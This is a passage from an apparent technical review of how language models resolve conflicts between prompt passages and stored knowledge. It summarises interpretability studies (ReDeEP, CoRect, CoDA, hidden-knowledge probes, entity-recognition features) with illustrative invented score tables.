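| The one based on the question | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| The one based on the unrelated statement | 1.10 | 2.28 |

The route from the statement differed much more between the two groups than the route from the question did. This looks closer to override, with recall still working but facing stronger competition. But the two groups contained different prompts, so the small drop from 1.37 to 1.10 could mean either that the statement weakened recall or that those questions had weaker answers from the start. There is a similar hint in the logit lens results, where the scores of the question-based answers began to differ between the groups around layer 14, slightly before those of the rival answers did, around layer 17.

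Cheng and colleagues then blocked attention to the unrelated statement in layers 17 and 24. In 1,000 prompts where the model had favored the answer from that statement, its average probability fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, while that of the question-based answer rose from 8.6% to 14.8%. The question-based answer became the more probable of the two in 465 prompts. So the model could often still produce it, although its probability would also rise if blocking attention had only lowered the other answer's score. The question-based answers weren't always true, since the experiment didn't require the model to know the facts.

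### Three regimes of conflict

Jeripity Venkata attributes some loss of recall to the presence of any context. He also distinguishes three situations, or regimes, to explain why studies disagree so much about how often models follow a false passage. Models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time in one earlier study, but followed the passage about 96% of the time in another.

In the first regime, the model reads a document and answers. He expects the quality of the document to matter most here, and he uses this to explain the two earlier results. The first study swapped one name for another in an existing passage, leaving details that still fitted the original name. The second used fluent passages written to support the false answer. In the second regime, the model gives its own answer before it sees the false document, and he expects the strength of its stored knowledge to matter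 most. In the third, the task specifies which source to use.

He tested this on five models released between 2024 and 2026, using 450 questions from PopQA, a set of simple factual questions. GPT-5.5 followed a false statement 98.4% of the time in the first regime and 84.0% in the second. In the second regime, all five models followed the false statement less often when the subject was popular, as measured by views of its Wikipedia page. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 84.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 53.8% for famous ones.

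In the first regime, the subject's popularity made little difference for four of the five models. This is expected if the passage suppresses recall, because a fact that isn't recalled can't affect the answer, however well known it is. But these models followed the false statement at least 94% of the time for both famous and obscure subjects, so there was little room for a difference. The fifth model, Llama 4 Maverick, followed it 94.7% of the time for obscure subjects but only 72.0% for famous ones, so its recall of the stored fact still seems to have competed with the passage.

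The third regime gives the clearest evidence that recall is not completely lost. With an instruction to answer only from the document, models followed the false statement nearly every time. With an instruction to use their own knowledge, and the same statement still in the prompt, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. If the statement alone had shut down recall, changing the instruction should not have made so much difference.

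The regimes are categories of prompts, not mechanisms. They help predict which answer a model will give, but override and suppression could both occur in any of them.

### Redefining a familiar word

If context suppressed stored associations completely, a word's familiar meaning should stop affecting the model's answers once the prompt redefines the word. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) tested this with a method based on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". The right answer was "forest", and the competing answer, based on the word's usual meaning, was "hospital". A control prompt replaced "doctor" with a neutral word such as "class" but kept the same two answers.

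In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the log-probability of "forest" exceeded that of "hospital" by about 16.6 with neutral words but by only 8.0 with "doctor". The familiar meaning of "doctor" cut the lead in half, but the model still favored the context's answer, "forest", which was about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital". In all 11 models, the average lead was smaller with familiar words, by 1.31 to 2.71. Those averages cover all the test items, so they don't show how large the effect was when the model favored the context's answer.

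A smaller lead could mean that "hospital" gained or that "forest" lost, the same problem as with the margins for names and pictures. Wang measured the two logits separately in five models with 1 to 2 billion weights. These tests redefined words as their opposites, such as "small" to mean "big", with "tiny" as the familiar competitor. He copied internal states from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at the positions of the redefined word, its new meaning and its later use in the question. This restored 92% to 106% of the lost lead on average.

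In four of the five models, the logit of the correct answer either barely rose or fell slightly, while that of the familiar competitor fell by 3.1 to 5.6. The familiar meaning therefore seems to have been raising the competitor's logit despite the new definition. A comparison with a third word would make this more certain.

Wang also repeated the test, taking the state for the new meaning from a different item. The competitor's score fell even further, but the correct answer's score fell so much that its lead was smaller than before the intervention. Measuring only the competitor's score would have made the intervention look successful.

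For three of the four kinds of redefinition, the familiar word interfered more when, without a definition, the model more strongly preferred that word's usual associate. Each extra unit of that preference added only 0.15 to 0.20 units of interference, whereas we might expect closer to one unit if the association had kept its full strength. Noise in the measurements could explain part of the shortfall, but the result is consistent with the definition weakening the association without removing it.

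## Stored knowledge that displaces a correct passage

A model can also give its stored answer when the passage in the prompt is correct. In the example from Ma and colleagues, the passage dates a housing scheme to 1980, but the model answers 1979. This failure undermines retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search tool adds documents to the prompt, often to correct or update what the model has stored.

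Here the prompt contains the correct answer, but stored knowledge can displace it in several ways. The scores in the table are invented and assume that attention heads copy "1980" from the passage and that late MLPs then add their outputs.

| | Attention adds to 1980 | MLPs add to 1980 | MLPs add to 1979 | Final scores (1980 / 1979) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage wins | 9 | 0 | 6 | 9 / 6 | 1980 |
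| Attention carries too little | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 / 6 | 1979 |
| MLPs lower the copied answer | 9 | −5 | 6 | 4 / 6 | 1979 |
| MLPs add more to the stored answer | 9 | 0 | 11 | 9 / 11 | 1979 |

In all three failures, "1979" scores 2 points higher than "1980". Attention works normally in the last two. Researchers would say that the MLPs "overwrite" the passage in both of these, but the MLPs reduce support for "1980" in only one.

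### ReDeEP's two scores

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 2 7B Chat on RAGTruth, a dataset of model-written answers, news summaries and descriptions. Human annotators had marked the statements that the source text contradicted or did not support. The researchers scored each attention head on its use of the source text and each MLP on how much it changed the prediction.

The *External Context Score* (ECS) starts from the 10% of passage tokens that a head attends to most while the model writes a token. Averaging the final-layer vectors of those passage tokens gives a vector e. The score is the cosine similarity between e and the final-layer vector x(L) of the token being written:

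ECS = e·x(L) / (|e| × |x(L)|)

The score is high when the model's output resembles the text that the head was reading.

The *Parametric Knowledge Score* (PKS) uses the logit lens to read the model's prediction just before and just after an MLP adds its output:

PKS = JSD(p before, p after)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a whole response, both scores are averages over its tokens.

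Sun and colleagues identified copying heads by using each head's weights to estimate how strongly it copies tokens across the vocabulary. Their "knowledge FFNs" are late MLPs whose PKS tends to be higher in hallucinated responses.

Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had a higher average ECS in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The difference tended to be larger for heads that copy more strongly (a correlation of 0.41). Late MLPs changed the prediction more in hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues concluded that in these responses the model relies too little on the passage and too much on stored knowledge.

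The two scores don't separate attention from MLPs as cleanly as their names suggest. The ECS uses the final-layer vector, which includes everything the MLPs have added. If attention correctly copies "1980" from the passage and a late MLP replaces it with "1979", the ECS can still fall. Every head's score uses this same vector, which may be why nearly all heads scored lower, including those that hardly copy.

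The PKS measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the passage gives the answer "1980", and an MLP changes the probabilities of "1980" and "1979" from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%. Its PKS is 0.37, the same as for an MLP that makes the opposite change. Stored knowledge that agrees with the passage may hardly raise the PKS, since it supports an answer that is already the most probable. This could explain why the PKS was lower for questions that the model could also answer correctly without the documents.

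Another problem with the data is that a statement can be unfaithful to a passage without coming from stored knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, the passage recommends weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for a 3D ultrasound, and weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. The model wrote that weeks 20 to 32 give the best pictures. Its stored answer was weeks 24 to 32, so it may have copied the wrong numbers from the passage.

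### Whether attention had read the evidence

A low ECS could mean that the heads attended to the wrong part of the passage, or that they attended to the right part and the model then lost the information. To find out which, Sun and colleagues split each passage into spans and found the one that received the most attention while the model was writing a hallucinated statement. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this span contained the evidence against the statement.

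A second check compared the span with another model's truthful answer to the same question. The span contained relevant information in 65.2% of cases. This check excluded responses with an above-average PKS, so unusually large changes by MLPs can't easily explain the remaining losses. Sun and colleagues suggest that negative heads, which lower the scores of copied tokens, may cause some of them. That would add another failure to the table, in which attention heads raise the score of "1980" and later heads lower it.

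These percentages probably overstate how often attention succeeded. The heads may attend to a span that contains the right fact but focus on other words in it, and attending to a word doesn't always mean copying it, as negative heads show. Even by this measure, attention missed the evidence in between a fifth and a third of cases.

Sun and colleagues also intervened on the model while it processed truthful responses. They replaced the attention patterns of the 32 strongest copying heads with random ones and, separately, multiplied the outputs of five knowledge MLPs by ten. Each change made the truthful responses less likely, and had a larger effect than the same change to other heads in the same layers or to MLPs in neighbouring layers. So these components can affect whether the model stays truthful. But a tenfold increase is far outside an MLP's normal range, and damaging the model can make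 a truthful response less likely without any stored answer replacing it.

Removing MLPs is a more direct test. Sun and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, using an existing measure of bias towards stored knowledge.

| Dataset | Unchanged | Without the layer 1 MLP | Without the layer 16 MLP | Without the layer 32 MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1.44% | 1.33% | −1.61% | 0.52% |
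| SQuAD | 5.10% | 3.30% | 2.18% | 1.24% |
| Natural Questions | 4.45% | no figure | 2.16% | 2.55% |

The bias fell every time, and fell more when the MLP came from the middle or the end of the network. This supports the view that MLPs help stored knowledge override the passage. The bias was small to begin with, though, and the measure doesn't show whether the model also lost other abilities.

### Detecting hallucinations with the scores

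ReDeEP is also a hallucination detector. It subtracts the use of the passage from the influence of the MLPs, with weights α and β chosen on separate data:

hallucination score = α × (sum of PKS over selected MLPs) − β × (sum of ECS over selected copying heads)

The table shows how well each part works alone. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one, so guessing would give 0.5. Dolly is a second dataset of tasks with accurate source texts.

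| Model and dataset | PKS only | ECS only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3 8B, RAGTruth | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.688 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly | 0.664 | 0.686 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 0.633 | 0.611 | 0.670 |

On RAGTruth, adding the PKS to the ECS improved detection by only 0.01 to 0.02. The ECS already includes the MLPs' effect on the final vector, so this small gain doesn't show that MLPs matter little. For Llama 3 8B on RAGTruth, the best version of the detector used 30 of the model's 32 MLPs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few late MLPs are harmful.

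A version that compares longer chunks of text did better. With Llama 2 7B, it reached 0.746 on RAGTruth and 0.795 on Dolly, while the best competing detectors reached 0.729 and 0.711. But this version uses a separate text-comparison model to measure how much the language model used the passage. Part of its success therefore comes from checking whether the response resembles the passage, which is only weak evidence of how the language model works internally.

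Sun and colleagues also used the scores to change the model's answers. Whenever a token's hallucination score passed a threshold, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the knowledge MLPs. With Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, GPT-4o judged the modified model more truthful on 155 examples and less truthful on 110, with 185 ties. The researchers always made the two changes together, so we can't tell which of them was needed for the gain.

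### When the correct answer leads and then loses

Ma and colleagues blame late MLPs more directly. They used the logit lens on 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. In all 500, stored knowledge conflicted with the passage and the model answered wrongly. In 282 of them (56%), the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final answer, which they call "parametric suppression". In 154 of these, the correct answer ranked first in the middle layers and then fell behind. In the other 128, it ranked first until the last layer.

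A change in rank doesn't identify the cause. In the last two rows of the invented example, "1980" leads until the MLPs act, but its own score falls in only one of them. Attention heads in the later layers could also have changed the ranking, and the winning answer might not have come from stored knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many episodes season 5 of a television series has. The correct answer, 111, led in the middle layers, but the model answered 5, a number it could have copied from the question.

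A lead at one layer also doesn't prove that the model had settled on an answer. The lead may have been tiny, and later layers normally keep revising the prediction. Ma and colleagues accept that some of the changes may be legitimate reasoning. To interpret the 56%, we would need to know how often a wrong answer takes the lead and then loses it on questions the model gets right. In the remaining 218 cases, the correct answer never ranked first. Attention may have carried too little information from the passage, or the stored answer may have been ahead from the start.

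### Correcting the MLPs

Ma and colleagues used this analysis to build CoRect, a method meant to undo the loss while the model is running. It first guesses the right token by running the model once with the full prompt and once with only the instructions, then identifying tokens that become more likely with the full prompt, averaged over the last few layers. Among these, it favours tokens that appear in the context and receive attention in the last layer.

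It then looks for MLPs that lower the chosen token t. If m(l) is the output of the MLP in layer l and u(t) is the token's output vector, the MLP counts as suppressive when

m(l)·u(t) < 0

CoRect replaces the output of each such MLP with

m(l) − α × (m(l)·u(t) / |u(t)|²) × u(t)

When α is 1, this removes the part that lowers the token's score. In the third row of the invented example, the −5 becomes 0 and "1980" has the higher score, 9 to 6. When α is 2, the −5 becomes +5.

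The rule would correct nothing in the fourth row, where the MLPs raise "1979" without lowering "1980". It would also count an MLP that lowers every token by 5 as suppressive, even though this leaves the answer unchanged.

CoRect raised the average score across six question-answering datasets by 5.4 to 13.5 percentage points in all four models tested. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on two of the datasets. It also includes context-aware decoding (CAD), an earlier method that compares runs with and without the passage and adjusts only the model's final output scores. In NQ-Swap, the "correct" answer is the false one that researchers put in the passage.

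| Model | Natural Questions: unchanged / CAD / CoRect | NQ-Swap: unchanged / CAD / CoRect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.5% / 67.3% / 72.7% | 70.5% / 79.4% / 80.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.7% / 68.2% / 71.2% | 60.7% / 80.1% / 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.3% / 33.5% / 56.3% | 44.5% / 65.7% / 70.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.2% / 46.9% / 49.0% | 49.3% / 74.6% / 76.5% |

These gains are useful, but they're weak evidence about what caused the errors. The correction always adds directly to the chosen token's score, so it helps whenever that token is a good guess, whatever made the model fail. CAD, which doesn't modify the MLPs, does about as well on NQ-Swap in two of the models. On NQ-Swap, CoRect also makes models more faithful to a passage even when it is false.

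One result fits the MLP explanation better. On Natural Questions, accuracy was highest when α was 1 and lower when it was 2, as we'd expect if the best correction only removes the suppression. But accuracy could also have dropped because a larger α does more damage when CoRect has chosen the wrong token.

### Weakening attention to the evidence

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, put the first failure in attention. In their account, attention to the relevant evidence weakens in the middle and late layers, and this allows the MLPs to dominate. They use the same two scores as ReDeEP, calculated for each layer and rescaled, and combine them into one ratio:

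CR(l) = (sum of PKS up to layer l) / (sum of PKS + sum of ECS up to layer l)

The ratio was nearly the same for factual and hallucinated tokens in the early layers but diverged sharply in the middle and late layers.

The ratio shows roughly where the two kinds of token diverge, but not whether attention or the MLPs changed first. For example, a PKS total of 2 and an ECS total of 6 give a ratio of 0.25. The ratio rises to 0.5 if either the ECS total falls to 2 or the PKS total rises to 6. MLPs can also lower the ECS, so a drop in the ECS wouldn't prove that attention had weakened.

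Shi and colleagues then changed attention in the layers where the ratio best separated the two kinds of token. They selected the context tokens that received the most attention overall. In each head, they increased attention to tokens with content similar to the selected ones and reduced attention to the rest. They didn't alter the MLPs.

This method, CoDA, made models follow the passage more often than ReDeEP's correction or ParamMute, which turns down selected MLPs. On HotpotQA, the score for agreement with the passage was 60.3 for the unmodified model, 68.4 with ReDeEP, 71.1 with ParamMute and 73.1 with CoDA. CoDA also beat both on the other five datasets, although it came second to other methods on two of them, according to the paper's figures.

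Correcting an error by strengthening attention doesn't show that attention caused it. With the invented scores, doubling what attention adds to "1980" would correct all three failures, giving final scores of 8 to 6, 13 to 6 and 18 to 11, but so would halving everything the MLPs add. Both changes affect the same margin, so changing one component can correct an error that the other caused.

### Attention to the wrong document

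Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, measured attention itself, which avoids the problem with the ECS. They gave 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, to Llama 3.2 3B and found the heads that attended to that document most. Only 37 of the model's 672 heads gave it more than 10% of their attention on average.

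The strongest of these "contextual heads" gave the relevant document 29.0% of its attention when the model answered correctly. When the model answered wrongly, the head gave 10.6% to the relevant document and 20.2% to one of the irrelevant ones. The model could answer all of these questions when it was given only the relevant document, so adding the other documents caused the wrong answers.

To test whether attention caused the errors, Zhu and colleagues changed the share of attention π that a head gave to the relevant document:

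new share = π^τ

The head's remaining attention shrinks or grows so that the total stays at 1. When τ is 0.1, an attention share of 10.6% becomes about 80%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Documents in the prompt | Attention to the relevant document | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 relevant, 19 irrelevant | unchanged | 59.0% |
| 1 relevant, 19 irrelevant | raised in 20 contextual heads | 91.6% |
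| 1 relevant, 19 irrelevant | lowered in 20 contextual heads | 32.0% |
| 1 relevant | unchanged | 84.7% |
| 19 irrelevant | unchanged | 27.6% |

Lowering attention in 20 heads left the model doing little better than it would have without the relevant document. Raising attention in up to 20 random heads hardly helped. This is strong evidence that a model can miss a correct answer in a document because a few heads attend to it too little.

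However, the experiment tests distraction rather than conflict with stored knowledge. The wrong answers could have come from the other documents. The successful intervention also used labels, which the model didn't have, to direct the heads to the right document. When Zhu and colleagues trained a general adjustment that increases attention to relevant text without labels, accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 67.1%.

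The strongest intervention also outperformed giving the model the relevant document alone, so it did more than remove the distraction. Copying that strong might also outweigh a stored answer, so the same intervention could work on errors that began in the MLPs.

### Which failure comes first

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing hallucinations, suggests that stored knowledge and weak attention may be parts of the same failure. The paper compares maps of a model's attention in two kinds of error. When the model ignored evidence in the prompt against a stored answer, its attention was spread thinly and missed the relevant words. When the model lacked the knowledge and followed a misleading text, its attention was concentrated on the misleading words.

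In Wu and colleagues' account, the thin attention comes first, and as a result strong stored knowledge pulls the model towards the answer it remembers and keeps it from extracting the evidence. But stored knowledge could instead cause the attention to fail. Early MLPs might recall "1979" before later heads attend to the passage, and where a head attends depends on the vector that the earlier layers have built. The attention maps can't establish the order, because they don't show what would happen if the attention changed, and because a diffuse pattern across a model can hide a few heads that attend strongly to the evidence.

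Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from their tasks. A prompt with 20 documents contains many irrelevant passages, so attention is more likely to land on the wrong text than when the prompt contains a single relevant passage. Sun and colleagues' findings are consistent with both failures, since the heads usually attended to the right text but missed it in a sizeable minority of cases.

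The conflict with CoDA is harder to resolve. Sun and colleagues think the model mostly loses the evidence after attending to it, while Shi and colleagues think attention to the evidence weakens first. Both use the same two scores and Llama models, so they differ more in interpretation than in findings. The check on which text the heads attended to favours Sun and colleagues, because it measures attention separately from its effect on the final answer, but it can't show how much the heads copied.

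A better test would compare the real housing scheme with an invented one, for which the model has no stored date. Both passages would give the date as 1980 in the same words, and the researcher would measure how much the copying heads add to "1980" relative to a year that neither the passage nor the model's weights support. If the heads add as much for the real scheme as for the invented one, attention has copied the passage's date and stored knowledge displaces it later. If they add less, stored knowledge has weakened the copying itself.

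## False answers when no passage conflicts

A model can also answer wrongly when the prompt contains only a question. Override and suppression don't directly explain these errors, because both describe how a passage keeps the model from giving a stored answer. But something like override can still occur when the weights support two competing answers. The model's own output also becomes part of its input, so an early mistake can affect the sentences that follow.

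A language model can answer a plain question falsely because it never learned the fact, because it learned the fact but fails to retrieve it for this question, or because it retrieves the fact and then loses it in later layers. The output can look the same in all three cases.

### Replacing the first wrong fact

In their second experiment, Sadi and colleagues tested the idea that a model has the right answer stored but cannot recover from its own early mistake. They gave three instruction-tuned models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B) 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions about mostly obscure facts. They kept 111 answers in which the model had stated a wrong fact and then based at least one further claim on it. ALLaM-2-7B, the smallest model, produced 72 of these answers.

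The researchers cut each answer off at the wrong fact and had the model continue from two versions, one with the correct fact in its place and one with a different wrong fact. They also asked each question again on its own. Two annotators, who didn't know which version they were reading, checked the later claims against a reference.

With the correct fact in place, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. On the 97 items where the model refused neither replacement, 45.4% of answers had a later error after the correct fact and 39.2% after the wrong one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). When asked the question on its own, the models answered correctly on only 2 of the 111 items. Sadi and colleagues conclude that these errors came from missing knowledge.

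The reason both replacements helped is less clear. The continuations were about as long as the originals, so the models didn't avoid errors by writing less. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any replacement may break the chain of claims that the original mistake supported, or that a new opening may happen to produce fewer invented claims. Their choice of items makes the second explanation more plausible. They picked answers that had already built on a mistake, so a new continuation would tend to contain fewer errors whatever fact it started from.

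The result may also not extend to better-known facts. SimpleQA is so hard that the largest Pythia and Mamba models in the earlier comparison each answered only 3 of 200 questions. Sadi and colleagues note that an earlier study used facts the models had learned, and found that models defended a wrong answer with claims they rejected when asked about them separately. An early mistake may therefore still lead models into further errors on familiar facts.

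A single wrong reply doesn't prove that the model never learned the fact. The model could have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it.

### Knowledge that a model holds but does not express

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured whether models hold more facts than they express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For one question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and calculate:

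K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The scores can come from the model's outputs or its internal states. Output scores include the probability of generating an answer and the probability of generating "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. For the internal score, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal state after it has processed a question and a proposed answer. They used separate questions for training, so the probe itself couldn't learn the tested facts. If the probe ranks answers better than every output score does, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

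One of the study's questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58 bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, so K, the fraction ranked correctly, was 0.375. The probability of "True" ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight. This looks a little like override, with a stored association between B58 and BMW competing against the right answer, but the experiment didn't measure what each part of the model contributed.

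The full test used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question from each of three models. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. In 7.2% of questions, the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

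Ranking all the candidate answers to a question gives better evidence of knowledge than judging one statement at a time, since a model can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. But ranking is closer to recognition than to recall, as when people recognise a name they couldn't have produced, because the probe works on a state that already includes the proposed answer.

This limits how useful the hidden knowledge is. Using the probe to choose among the model's sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer wherever the samples lacked it, so much of the hidden knowledge helped only after they had supplied the answer. The study shows that knowledge can stay out of the output, but not that any component suppresses it.

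### Facts that some questions retrieve and others do not

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. They used only the model's answers, which let them test commercial models. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and asked it either to complete the sentence or to answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model passed either test.

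To count as knowing the fact, the model had to answer four questions without the article, two in each direction with different wordings. For example, it had to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them (the paper's introduction gives 25% to 33%). With reasoning, the failures fell to 11% or 12%.

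These definitions make recall look worse than storage, because a model needs to pass only one of the two storage tests but all four recall tests. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would pass at least one storage test 99% of the time, but all four recall tests only 66% of the time. It would seem to fail to recall a third of what it had stored, even though the tests were equally hard. Calderon and colleagues chose this contrast deliberately, because they argue that one success is enough to show storage, while real knowledge shouldn't depend on the wording. But the reported gap isn't the share of facts that a typical question fails to retrieve.

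Two other results are more convincing. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, but only 74% when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models had therefore stored the link between the two names in both directions, but had more trouble producing the answer when the question was reversed.

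Reasoning also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to reason had stored but not recalled, compared with 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored. Some of the recovery could be inference from related facts, but each question needed only one fact, so better retrieval is the simpler explanation.

These findings are compatible with the experiment on wrong first facts, because Calderon and colleagues tested fairly prominent facts and their best models were much larger than ALLaM-2-7B. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. When a small model gives a false answer to an obscure question, missing knowledge is still a likely explanation.

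### Giving the model the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models only the first token of the correct answer as a hint and let them finish it. They tested 16 open models on three sets of English questions, excluding single-token answers because the hint would reveal them completely. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Random first tokens made every model less accurate, and plausible but wrong first tokens also reduced accuracy in checks on Llama 3.1.

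The truth of the inserted text mattered in the study by Sok and colleagues, unlike in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues. But Sok and colleagues checked whether the model could complete the answer itself, while Sadi and colleagues supplied the whole answer and counted errors in the text that followed. The questions in the two studies also differed in difficulty.

A first token also provides a hint. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. To check for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's answer. They matched the pairs so that the model had initially assigned the two tokens similar probabilities, and used only questions where the correct first token wasn't among the model's likely candidates.

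The correct and wrong hints changed the answer about equally often. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct hint changed it on 74% of questions and the wrong hint on 78%. However, the four models tested were more confident in the rest of the answer after the correct hint than after the wrong one on 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. This suggests that the models had some knowledge of many of these answers, but these rates are only modestly above chance, so some of the corrected answers were probably good guesses.

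In 43% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, a token that could begin a correct answer was already among the likely first tokens, but the model generated a different one. The weights may have supported both a right and a wrong answer, with stronger support for the wrong one. This would be the closest equivalent of override in a prompt with no passage. But Sok and colleagues measured the model's output probabilities, so we can't tell whether recall of the right answer was strong but a wrong answer scored higher, or whether recall was weak from the start.

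### Answers that become less likely in the last layer

A model can also retrieve the right answer and then lower its probability. Lv and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 225 prompts that contained no false statement, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Using the logit lens, they found that the capital overtook the country's name in layer 10 and then lost probability in layer 11, the final layer.

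They describe two steps that move probability from the capital to common words. First, most attention heads in the last layer attend to the first token of the prompt, and some of them add common tokens such as "the" and "and" to the final position. The last MLP then moves the final position's vector towards an average of all token vectors, weighted by how often each token occurs in the training text.

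The negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 contribute little to this. They mainly lowered the score of the country's name, and disabling them raised the capital's probability only slightly. This is consistent with copy suppression, because the prompt contains "France" but not "Paris".

Lv and colleagues propose that the last layer protects the model from overconfidence. Training penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the next word is "not", a model that gave it a probability of 0.001% receives a penalty of 11.5, while one that gave it 1% receives 4.6. Keeping some probability on common words therefore avoids occasional large penalties. The researchers call their evidence for the MLP's role anecdotal, because they could test it only in GPT-2 models.

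They also tried to remove the effect. First, they made the last layer's heads attend only to the final position, which stopped them bringing in common tokens from the start of the prompt. This raised the capital's probability just before the last MLP from 13.41% to 31.68%. To reduce the MLP's effect, they approximated its output m as a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer's heads, a(1) to a(H), and the vector x entering the layer, plus a constant vector b:

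m ≈ b + w(1)a(1) + ... + w(H)a(H) + w(x)x

They then subtracted b, which pointed in nearly the same direction as the average token vector (cosine similarity 0.933). The paper reports that the capital's final probability rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. An appendix gives a starting point of 15.51%, probably because that figure already includes the effect of the change to attention.

The pattern differs in larger models. In Llama 2 7B, the attention heads in the last layer raised the probability of the correct capital, and only the MLP reduced it.

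This mechanism probably causes few false answers. It moves probability towards words such as "not" and "the", which can make a reply less useful without making the model name the wrong city. If the last layer reduces the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" by the same factor, "Paris" stays ahead. Lv and colleagues note that earlier work missed the drop in the correct answer's probability because it tracked the answer's rank, which stayed at the top. Their tests covered only facts with a known correct answer. Removing a general limit on confidence could also make a model more confident in its wrong answers. The experiments with passages described earlier give stronger evidence of right answers that lead and then lose to wrong ones.

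### Familiar names that switch off refusal

When a model lacks a fact, whether it answers "I don't know" depends partly on a different kind of inhibition, which suppresses refusal instead of the fact.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for *features* in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. By default, the model treats the subject of a question as unfamiliar and tends to decline to answer. Features for familiar entities, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, inhibit this response, so the model answers questions about them.

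This can go wrong when the model recognises a name but knows little about the person. The example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact in question, and the model then guesses. These invented scores show how:

| | Right answer | Best wrong guess | "I can't answer" | Output |
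|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar name, fact not stored | 2 | 3 | 9 | Declines |
| Familiar name, fact not stored | 2 | 3 | 1 | Wrong guess |
| Familiar name, fact stored | 8 | 3 | 1 | Right answer |

Only the score for declining changes between the first two rows. The right answer scores 2 in both, so the model gives the false answer without any loss of recall. Strengthening recall wouldn't help, because the model has no stored fact to recall, but restoring the refusal would.

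Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found related features with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into simpler directions. Some directions indicated whether the model recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers report that changing these directions could make a model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They found the directions in a base model, but changing them also affected refusals in the chat version, so chat training seems to have reused a signal that the model already had.

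However, refusal and recall may not be fully separate. In an initial exploration, Ferrando and colleagues also found that these directions disrupt the attention of later heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the final position. A model that wrongly treats a known entity as unfamiliar might therefore retrieve less of its stored knowledge, as well as being more likely to refuse. This would weaken recall much as suppression of stored knowledge does, but without a passage to cause it.

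## What interventions on a model can and cannot prove

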